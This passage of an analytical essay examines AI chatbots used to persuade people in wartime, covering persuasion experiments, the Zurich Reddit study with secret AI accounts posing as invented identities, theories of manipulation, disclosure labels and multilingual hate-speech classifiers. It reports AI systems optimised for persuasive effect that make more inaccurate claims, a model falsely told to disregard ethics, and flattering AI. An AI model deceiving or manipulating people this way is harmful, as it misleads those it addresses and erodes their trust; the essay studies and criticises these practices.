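Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. Providing information helped far more. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points.

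Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to about 50 words per reply and a minute and a half to write each one. Under those limits it performed as well as they did, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from producing more claims than a person could type in the same time. A service that runs on short text messages, as many would have to in a war, would probably lose most of that advantage.

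### What happens if a deployer only measures effect

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop.

One method of increasing persuasion shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, without checking whether it was true. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

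If a charity wants to calm the young men by the river, tests several versions of a chatbot on them and keeps whichever changes their ratings most, it will probably end up with something like the most persuasive setups in the study. The average setup there made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive ones made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Over a thousand conversations, the charity would send out about 6,600 inaccurate claims instead of about 900, while its measured results improved.

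Listeners are unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 study, whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of its claims were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found similarly that an assistant arguing for false answers to factual questions persuaded people at least as often as one arguing for true answers.

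Even so, the false claims don't appear to make the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of packing in so many claims, so a deployer who insists on accuracy may get fewer claims but has no reason to think that lies would have been more persuasive.

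A deployer has to ask for accuracy separately, because a persuasive message isn't necessarily accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them. But that instruction depends on the information the model has, and few models have current local information, such as whether there are police at a ford tonight.

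### How long it lasts, and whether anyone acts on it

Changes of opinion that vanish in a week might still stop a raid planned for tomorrow, but they won't do much for a conflict that has lasted decades. Studies have found different durations for these effects, and some of the most discouraging results are recent. One comes from *Can AI help reduce prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot raised Americans' support for transgender rights.

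| Study | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic theory down 13.1 points | About half the change left after five to six weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions moved towards the model's position | 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month |
| Walter | Polarisation over Ukraine down about 20 percentage points | Still detectable after a month |
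| Kim and colleagues | Warmer feelings towards the other party | Nearly all effects gone after a month |
| Crabtree and colleagues | More support for transgender rights | Gains had diminished after a week |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions moved by 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |

AI can also get people to act, at least in small ways. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

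Tappin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations' effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, and information, which reliably changes opinions, did not explain why people acted. This should worry anyone who hopes to prevent violence. A chatbot could change what people think of the other side without affecting whether they join an attack, or the reverse.

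### An AI that only asks questions

A facilitator keeps a discussion going and leaves the conclusions to the people in it. An AI can do this without determining which side is right, which is a large advantage in a war.

*E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such a system in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban took power. The researchers put 128 Afghans into 32 online groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. The groups spent two hours drafting a proposal on Afghanistan's frozen assets abroad, then three days on a plan for improving informal settlements. Participants saw one another's ethnicity but not their names.

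Three quarters of the groups had a chatbot called "AI facilitator", whose profile picture also said "AI". It sorted each comment into issues, ideas and arguments for or against, then followed fixed rules to post a question. It was not a large language model. If someone suggested cultural exchange programmes, it might ask, "What are the merits of this idea?" It gave no opinion on the assets, the settlements or anybody's ethnic group.

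The researchers measured prejudice by asking how close a relationship people would accept with a member of the other group, from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in the groups with a facilitator and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in the groups without one. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two trends was (p = 0.012). Anxiety about dealing with the other group also fell slightly in the groups with a facilitator and didn't change in the others.

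The result is encouraging but uncertain. The two trends differ by 0.76 points, but 0.54 of that is the gap between the groups before the discussions began. By the end they were only 0.22 apart. The people without a facilitator may have started with unusually low scores by chance and then returned to normal. There were only eight groups without a facilitator, and the analysis treated their members as independent although they had been talking to each other for days. All the participants had degrees and spoke English. The researchers did not check whether the effect outlasted the discussions.

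If the rise without a facilitator was real, it fits the result of the Congolese talk show, which also got people discussing ethnic tensions and left them less tolerant. Sahab and colleagues cite an earlier Afghan study in which unsupervised contact between groups made matters worse. The facilitator may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the conversation from doing harm.

An older system took almost the opposite approach and encouraged some confrontation. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019), 48 pairs of Hebrew-speaking and Arabic-speaking students in Israel built a comic strip about the conflict, with each student working in their own language. The students chose from 157 prepared phrases that experts had scored for how much each would inflame or calm either side.

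If a story stayed too polite, the program asked the pair to choose phrases that reflected their points of view. Once the story became heated enough, the program asked for ideas that might resolve the conflict. Participants' attitudes toward the other side improved about as much as they did with a trained human mediator. The designers feared that politeness would just hide the disagreement, and a chatbot told to calm everyone down could easily encourage that kind of politeness.

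### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wartime project that looked for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A team ran it from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. The final joint round had about 138 participants, who were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, or Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

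Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to find out what it would refuse to hear from the others. Israeli Jews named justification of the 7 October attack as one of their red lines. In the talks that followed, participants worried that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack had happened, so they worked out a distinction between justifying an act, which means claiming it was right, and explaining it, which means saying what caused it. The distinction proved useful for the rest of the process.

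The joint round had four steps:

1. Participants anonymously answered open questions in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on a sample of each other's answers. Software estimated the votes they had not cast.
2. An algorithm picked out the answers likely to win support on every side.
3. A GPT-4 model grouped these answers into distinct ideas and drafted a clear statement of each, keeping participants' own words where it could. Native speakers and representatives of the sides then reviewed the drafts.
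4. Everyone was invited to vote on the final statements, without AI inferring any votes.

To measure common ground, the team mainly used the lowest level of agreement in any group. For a statement *s* and groups *G*,

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_G a(s, G)$$

where *a(s, G)* is the share of group *G* that agrees. Imagine that 100 people from one side and 25 from the other vote on a statement, and that 95% of the first group and 40% of the second support it. Overall, 84% of the voters agree, which sounds like a consensus, but the lowest level is 40%, and the statement fails.

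By this stricter measure, at least 84% of every group supported each of the ten final statements. The statement with the lowest support called for pressing governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace. At least 92% of every group supported an "immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", and at least 96% supported recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

Nobody measured whether the process changed anyone's mind, and there was no control group. The participants were peacebuilders, who are hardly typical of either population, and Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as public opinion. The process may only have uncovered existing agreement. That could still be valuable, since many people at the time doubted that any such agreement existed.

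A Palestinian participant could also see how actual Israelis had voted, which is better evidence of Israeli opinion than a chatbot's word. The AI affected the result, because whoever drafts a statement can soften or sharpen it. But people from each side could reject the draft, and voters could reject the statement.

Unlike argument, facilitation needs people from both sides who are willing to take part, and it is slow. It took three days in Afghanistan and several months in this case, which is too long when a rumour needs a response the same night.

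### From paid volunteers to people at war

The experiments with arguing chatbots show that people will shift somewhat on quite entrenched beliefs when a model responds to their particular reasons for holding them. In the contest with the debaters, AI's advantage held across ages, political views and nearly every other subgroup the researchers examined. Responding to people's reasons probably also works in countries at war, though the size of the effect is probably different.

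The first problem is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Survey participants are paid to finish the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the 2026 study. Suppose a charity offers its chatbot to 2,000 young men and 100 of them have a full conversation. Even if it moves each of them by 13 points, average opinion among the 2,000 moves by 0.65 points. The 100 will probably also be more open-minded than the rest, or have more free time.

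Trust will also be harder to earn. Rabb and colleagues worry that conspiracy believers may see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy. An American who suspects a university of this is usually wrong, but the suspicion may well be correct when an enemy army runs the chatbot.

People at war also have evidence from their own experience. If soldiers from the other side killed a man's brother, he isn't mistaken about that, and giving him many facts about how few of them commit atrocities may only insult him. He may also suffer for changing his mind, because he would have to face his friends if he refused to join a raid, whereas a survey participant can lower a rating in private.

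Language is another gap in the evidence. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion in Hebrew with 200 people, partly through conversations on Telegram. Telegram conversations are closer to how many people in conflicts use their phones, but the topics were civil policy, not the war.

The results should apply best to old, checkable falsehoods about the other group, because the evidence already exists and nobody has to act on it immediately. They apply much less well to new rumours, and there are almost no results on changing support for violence.

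Researchers could start with the old falsehoods and measure behavior, such as what people pass on to others. In the study of models that promote conspiracy theories, people who had a debunking conversation wrote much more accurate mock social media posts. Nobody has yet tried this in a village in conflict, where the next message might be about an armed threat nearby.

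## When does persuading people in danger become manipulation?

Unlike the participants in the chatbot experiments, who agreed to join a study and few of whom stood to lose much if the model misled them, the young men by the river have not agreed to anything, and one of them could die because of what he reads tonight. Manipulation is roughly influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Each part of that definition comes from a different theory, and the theories disagree about messages that a peacebuilder might reasonably want to send.

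### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) reviews attempts to define it. Every definition fits some obvious cases and misses others.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning, but this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it would cover subliminal advertising if that worked the way people imagine, because viewers would want a drink without having weighed it up. It would cover almost nothing else, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about it. A looser version covers any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. That would often include asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he plans to do, an ordinary moral argument that tends to work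 through feeling more than fact.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with groundless jealousy. This account suits wartime messages because it counts fear as faulty only when the danger is too small to justify it, rather than treating all emotion as suspect.

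Peer pressure is the hardest counterexample to Noggle's view that manipulating people means getting them to make a mistake. Friends who tell a young man that they'll despise him if he stays at home may be telling the truth, but many people would still say they were manipulating him. Noggle has since replied that such pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

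Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Nagging is the obvious problem for the claim that manipulation is hidden, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what is going on.

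The last account defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, so it easily covers nagging. In an early example, a doctor makes clear that he'll be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient takes it. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Most philosophers who hold this view therefore say only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

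Some writers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative, and whether that feature is objectionable. This is the most useful advice for someone who has to approve a message quickly.

### Six messages for the young men

Suppose the schoolteacher, or a charity working with her, is considering six ways to keep the young men from crossing the river:

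- **A true correction:** "I rang two people at the camp, and they saw no guns."
- **An appeal to empathy:** "Their children are as frightened tonight as ours are."
- **A warning of punishment:** "The police will arrest anyone who crosses."
- **A soap opera:** the hero of a radio drama refuses to join a raid.
- **A tailored message:** a model reads one young man's posts, learns that his brother died in an earlier raid, and writes, "Your mother has already buried one son."
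- **A false local persona:** software writes, "I'm a mother from your village, and I beg you to stay."

| Message | Does it bypass reasoning? | Does it trick him? | Is the influence hidden? | Does it apply pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True correction | No | No, unless it leaves out something important | No | No |
| Appeal to empathy | Only on the loose version | No, if the children are probably frightened | No | Slightly, through guilt |
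| Warning of punishment | No | Only if it exaggerates the risk | No | Yes, if the police send it |
| Soap opera | Only on the loose version | No, if it portrays life fairly | Perhaps, if he doesn't know it has a purpose | No |
| Tailored message | Only on the loose version | No, if it doesn't exaggerate | Yes | Some |
| False local persona | No, he reasons from a false premise | Yes | Yes | Some, through guilt |

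None of the accounts gives much reason to object to the true correction. The schoolteacher could still mislead people with it, for example by leaving out that a third person at the camp had seen strangers arrive. The false persona is manipulation on both accounts that deal with deception. The bypassing account has trouble classing it as manipulation, since the young man may reason perfectly well about what a neighbour's plea should mean to him while falsely believing that the plea comes from a neighbour.

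Whether the warning is a threat depends on who sends it. When the schoolteacher tells the raider what the police will do, she is describing a consequence she doesn't control. When the police tell him, they are threatening him, though few people would object to police threatening to arrest a raider. Pressure can be manipulative without being wrong. The Stanford entry raises the related point that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation at all.

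Soap operas are easier to defend than the table suggests. Audiences expect a drama to play on their emotions, and most philosophers would see little wrong with it. *Musekeweya* shifted Rwandan listeners' sense of how people should behave, but everyone knew it was fiction. A fake documentary with the same plot would be harder to defend because it would present that fiction as fact.

The accounts disagree most about the tailored message. On Noggle's account it may be fine, because the message is true and it is fitting to feel grief for a brother when deciding whether to join a raid. On the hidden-influence account it is troubling because the recipient doesn't know why he received it. If the schoolteacher said the same words to his face, he would know how she knew about his brother, and he could tell her to leave his family out of it.

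When software chooses the messages, there may be nobody who intended to mislead. In the experiments on political persuasion, one system sent whichever reply had the highest predicted effect. Several philosophers hold that manipulators must believe the reasons they offer are bad. By that standard the system was not manipulating anyone, and its operator probably wasn't either. Michael Klenk's view fits the case better. He argues that someone manipulates people by trying to influence them without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. A charity that chose messages only by how many young men they kept at home would be manipulating those men in this sense, even if every message were true.

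### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran a large, unauthorised test of false personas by secretly operating AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. The forum had about 3.8 million members and banned undisclosed AI content. Its users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their view.

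Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply. Some were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harm before it was posted.

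The accounts used invented identities. *META*, the forum moderators' announcement to their members (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told their model that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

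The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers only after data collection had ended. They objected that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that the AI had profiled members who never signed up for it. They also said the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, told her followers the experiment was "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands.

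The researchers replied that they had to keep users unaware because paid volunteers who know they are in a study don't behave like people whom a hostile bot approaches without warning. They thought the public needed to know how persuasive such bots could be, and pointed out that they had challenged only people who had asked to be challenged. They also said the ethics committee had approved the work, but *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) quotes a university spokeswoman as saying the committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal, and the team decided not to publish.

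### Did the good aim excuse it?

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, says researchers may go without advance consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. When they work inside a community, she says, they also need permission from whoever looks after it.

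The Zurich team could fairly argue that it needed secrecy, at least to measure how people respond to bots they haven't noticed. But it had no good reason to bypass the moderators, who could have agreed without telling every member. The moderators say they would have refused, but that is a poor reason for not asking. Hurst thinks that using a bot that posed as a trauma counsellor probably also took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen that.

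Her conditions would be even harder to meet in the district by the river. A charity running invented "local mothers" would be trying to keep the young men at home, not to learn how people respond to secret bots, so it would have to show that neither an honest message nor a real mother could persuade them to stay. The risks are also well beyond those of daily life. The charity would need permission from both communities, since the herders also have to live with whatever the fake mothers say about them.

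The debrief is the most revealing condition. The charity might, for example, have to tell the villagers a week later that the woman who had begged their sons to stay was a program. If it couldn't bear to send that message, it already knows they would object to the method.

### Did the good result excuse it?

AI replies based only on the post won deltas 17% of the time, personalised ones 18%, and those from a model trained on winning comments 9%, compared with 3% for people's comments. But the researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed only 478, because they left out posts whose authors later deleted them. If people who disliked the exchange were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* also criticises the study for not controlling for other bots and trolls.

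The figures can't justify the false identities, because the experiment didn't test their effect separately. The Decoder suggests that they were part of the personalised condition. If so, false identities and profiling together added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If the other conditions used false identities too, nobody knows whether the comments would have worked as well without them.

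A delta also shows only that a post's author found an argument convincing, not that the new opinion was more accurate or more humane than the old one. The forum's rules required each direct reply to challenge the post, so the accounts argued against whatever the author believed. One blamed the West for the war in Ukraine, and another proposed resettling the Palestinians under international supervision.

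Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, worried that even people who had never received one of the comments might stop trusting that they weren't debating with bots. She questioned whether the forum could work without that trust. If people in a village learned that some of the pleading mothers were software, a woman who actually has a son in the group would find it harder to be believed.

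### If a lie would stop a massacre

It's still hard to accept that nobody may ever lie to save lives. The Stanford entry describes a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. Almost everyone thinks he should. If they're right, a sufficiently terrible outcome can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. The same reasoning seems to apply to a false message that keeps fifty men from attacking a camp.

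Philosophers disagree about whether a lie in such a case is still wrong. Some think the wrong is *outweighed*, so that the lie remains wrong to some extent but is better than letting people die. Others think it is *defeated*, so that in these circumstances the lie isn't wrong at all, much as a feint isn't wrong in football. The first view still requires looking for an honest method before lying, while the second gives no moral reason to do so.

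For wartime messages, "outweighed" is surely the right answer. The young men haven't agreed to play a game in which people deceive them. Many of them are frightened for their families and have done nothing yet, unlike the woman who planted the bomb.

The interrogator also knows more than the schoolteacher. He knows there is a bomb, he is lying to one person, and he will soon find out whether the lie worked. She can't be sure the men will go, and her message will reach the whole group. If she writes that soldiers are guarding the ford, some of the men may stay at home, but a family afraid of the herders may walk there in the dark to be near the soldiers.

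To justify the lie, she has to compare it with the best true message, which takes some arithmetic. The lie does better only if

$$(p_T - p_L) \times N > d \times k \times v$$

Here *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are the chances of an attack after the true message and after the lie, and *N* is the number of people an attack would kill. *d* is the chance that people discover the lie, *k* is the number of later alarms, and *v* is the number of lives lost per later alarm because people no longer believe her.

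Suppose an attack would kill 20 people and has a 30% chance of happening if she does nothing, 15% if she sends the truth and 10% if she lies. On average, the lie saves one more life than the truth. But if the lie has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would lead to 1.5 more deaths in each of ten later alarms, the expected loss is three lives. That is more than the one life the lie saves, so she should tell the truth.

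The numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour the lie. If the truth would save no one tonight, the lie saves four lives and leads to three deaths. That is the best case for a threshold, and the appeal to trust doesn't fully answer it. But a village that ignores her true warnings may ignore her false ones too. The people most tempted to lie probably overestimate the lie's effect, since they have seldom measured it.

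Any side in a war can also use this excuse, because each can sincerely believe that the other is about to commit a massacre. Many people who repeated the accusations that came before the Rwandan genocide probably thought they were warning their neighbours. A rule that permits lying whenever the speaker believes a massacre is near therefore permits the herders' militia, the farmers' militia and the army all to lie. A rule that requires strong evidence and an independent check would be safer, but an organisation with time for that check usually has time to find the elder whom the young men respect, and so has less need to lie.

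None of this makes every lie equally bad. Suppose a herder hears men outside and shouts that his brothers are coming with guns. He is bluffing to save his own life, he may have nothing else to protect him, and he faces the consequences if the bluff fails. Patricia Greenspan notes that people often defend manipulation as a tactic for those whose position leaves them few open ways to act. That defence fits the herder well. It doesn't fit an army or a foreign charity, which has other means and won't be there if its invention goes wrong. (The laws of war allow armies to deceive enemy fighters in some ways, but the frightened families in the village group aren't enemy fighters.)

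The threshold is best understood as a reason not to blame a desperate person for lying. It gives an organisation very little reason to plan a lie, because a deployer who builds one into a system has decided that it will be justified in situations nobody has seen yet.

### Fear, grief and a single source of news

People under threat are easier to manipulate. Their need for safety may make them give in to pressure they would otherwise resist, and those with no other source of news can't easily find out that a message is false. *Online Manipulation* cites a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A system that reads a village's messages could just as easily identify people who are grieving and write to them on the evening after a funeral.

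Silence would leave frightened people with the rumour, even if their fear looks like a reason to leave them alone. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence others. She also describes an opposite vice of doing too little, such as failing to offer useful advice or letting someone do something very dangerous without trying to stop him. A schoolteacher who says nothing because the young men are too upset to think clearly errs in this second way.

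On Noggle's standard, both fear and calm are faulty if they don't fit the danger, so fear isn't in itself a defect that the message should remove. If the charity doesn't know whether anyone is coming, a soothing message that gets the village to sleep is manipulation, even if the motive is kind. An accurate message might leave people quite anxious: "We have reached two people at the camp and they saw no weapons. We haven't reached anyone at the ford. Keep your guards, and don't cross."

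Senders should therefore give vulnerable people more help with facts and show more restraint in how they persuade them. A message should say what is known, how the sender knows it, and whom else to ask, including someone who might contradict the sender. It should not use the death of a recipient's brother to persuade him, even when what it says about the brother is true. Deployers lose very little by not using personal profiles, since tailoring added almost nothing in the Zurich experiment or in the much larger British one.

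People who worry about manipulation can also become too ready to override others. Sarah Skwire, criticising a book about sales tricks, suggests that its authors call a practice manipulative because they dislike what customers then choose. An outside organisation that dislikes a farmer's decision to stay on his land could likewise conclude that he is staying only because of fear or propaganda. But he may know more than the organisation does about his land and about what happens to people who abandon theirs.

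### Does disclosure solve the problem?

Disclosure means telling the audience who is behind a message and that an AI wrote it. This at least partly addresses hidden influence, but not other kinds of manipulation. A message can still contain a threat or a false claim about soldiers at the ford, even if it is labelled "AI-generated" and signed by the police.

Deployers often fear that labeling a message as AI-generated will ruin its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, just before European rules began to require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group got no disclosure. Another saw a card and a banner saying that the content was AI-generated. The third group saw these too, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions,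 including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The label didn't reduce the effect, mainly because people could tell without it. At least 98% in every group realised they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A villager who receives a plea from an invented mother doesn't know that an AI wrote it, so the result can't show how a label would change the plea's effect.

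Revealing the instructions sharply cut the shift, to 6.3 points. People also judged the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, and they supported stronger penalties against the campaign. They didn't become noticeably angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without disclosure.

This is close to a direct test of the hidden-influence account. The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that works only because the target doesn't know how it works. By that measure, about half of the chatbot's effect depended on people not knowing its purpose. The true share may be smaller, because the card also revealed an order to conceal, which would make anyone suspicious. A charity with no such order to reveal might lose less of its effect by disclosing its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the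 method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show how much less.

Other warnings have done less to protect people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that flattered them. Labels warning about the flattery made the AI seem less objective but had little effect on its influence. Perhaps praise is harder to discount than a stranger's argument about policy. Someone planning revenge who confides in an agreeable chatbot may well be influenced in the same way, and a warning label is unlikely to be enough to protect them.

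An AI label may do the most harm to a plain correction of a rumour, because the correction's value depends entirely on its accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers think labelled material is less accurate, though the label had few wider effects. The sender can partly make up for this by naming the person who checked the claim, since readers have more reason to trust a known volunteer at the ford than the software that translated her report into Pokomo.

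When naming that volunteer would put her in danger, the service can say that it is withholding her name for her safety. This conceals her name without deceiving anyone. A village could also agree to such limits beforehand. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok to suggest that people can consent to a type of secrecy even when nobody can tell them about each case. Villagers might well accept unnamed sources, or a short delay before the service confirms a true alarm, but they would probably be much less willing to accept invented mothers.

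Disclosure also shows which messages shouldn't come from an AI. Rieger and Haim argue that human speakers give counter-speech the authenticity that makes it meaningful, and apologies are a good example. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as written with AI help. Suppose a farmers' elder wants to apologise to the herders for an earlier raid. They will look for signs in his words that he means them, and they are right to give those signs less weight if a model chose the words, so he would do better to send a voice note in his own words, even a clumsy one.

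## What goes wrong when an AI lacks knowledge of the war it speaks about?

A message can be open about its sender and purpose and still be wrong about the war. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) describes a post in Afan Oromo, one of Ethiopia's main languages, that Facebook automatically translated into near-incoherent English. Readers of the translation couldn't tell who had acted against whom, or whether the author was attacking someone, defending them or only reporting events. An AI that replied based on the translation might have mistaken a victim for an attacker and rebuked them.

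Better translation would fix that mistake, but an AI that reads every language perfectly can still have the wrong facts or reply to the wrong people.

### Amharic and Afan Oromo

During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022, hate speech spread faster than social media companies found or removed it. Chala tested three classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories, on 838 posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo. Amharic is the federal government's working language, and Afan Oromo has more native speakers. Two people had labelled each post by hand, and 597 were hate speech.

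| Classifier | Amharic hate speech caught | Afan Oromo hate speech caught |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective, on English translations | 11% | 9% |
| A model for African languages, trained on Amharic hate speech | 64% | 17% |
| A model for Amharic only | 56% | Not tested |

Perspective supports neither language and rejected every untranslated post, so Chala gave it human translations. The second model did far worse in Afan Oromo because its training data contained no hate speech in that language.

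These figures may slightly understate how well the models perform, since Chala masked explicit slurs before the test. The audit also didn't cover large chatbots, which may read both languages better. But a developer's own test scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed hate and false alarms, the Amharic model had scored 0.92 on data like its training data, but it scored 0.68 on Chala's posts.

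Hateful posts in these languages often rely on proverbs, religious phrases or changing nicknames for a group, so a keyword filter will miss such posts. It will also flag posts that quote hateful words to condemn them. Of the 20 Amharic posts that the best classifier wrongly flagged, 17 were counter-speech.

Fluency in the main language isn't enough either. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* reports on a study by the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers included former content moderators. The researchers found that the platforms favoured skills in the region's dominant languages and neglected dialects, customs and social context.

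### What experienced counter-speakers want to know

Even someone who understands every word of a post may not know enough to answer it. In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), five British charities that work on online violence against women looked at real abusive posts and discussed how to respond. They wanted to know when a post went up, how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and whether the author knew the victim.

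How participants would respond depended on who had posted the abuse and how old the post was. Some preferred sarcasm for an abuser with a huge following and kindness for a teenager who might be drifting towards extremism. They might leave an old post alone because a reply could draw new attention to it. Some of the charities had strict rules against engaging with abusers at all.

Dinkar and colleagues also reviewed 74 computer science studies of counter-speech and found that their data generally lacked this information. About 43% of the studies didn't mention which group the hate speech targeted. The charities' work had nothing to do with war, and nobody tested whether their replies worked better. But the schoolteacher with the river rumour would know most of what the charities asked about, while a chatbot given only the pasted text would know none of it.

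### Planted stories and data voids

Many chatbots search the web before answering questions about current events. If reliable outlets have published little on the subject, much of what the search finds may come from one side in the war. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void, and according to Odessa Journal, Russia and pro-Kremlin networks exploit these voids.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. The Insider, an investigative news site, reports that 28.5% of answers about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO cited Russian sources, compared with 10% or fewer of the answers about refugees or war crimes. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it,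 but readers saw this article beside verified news with no sign that it came from RT.

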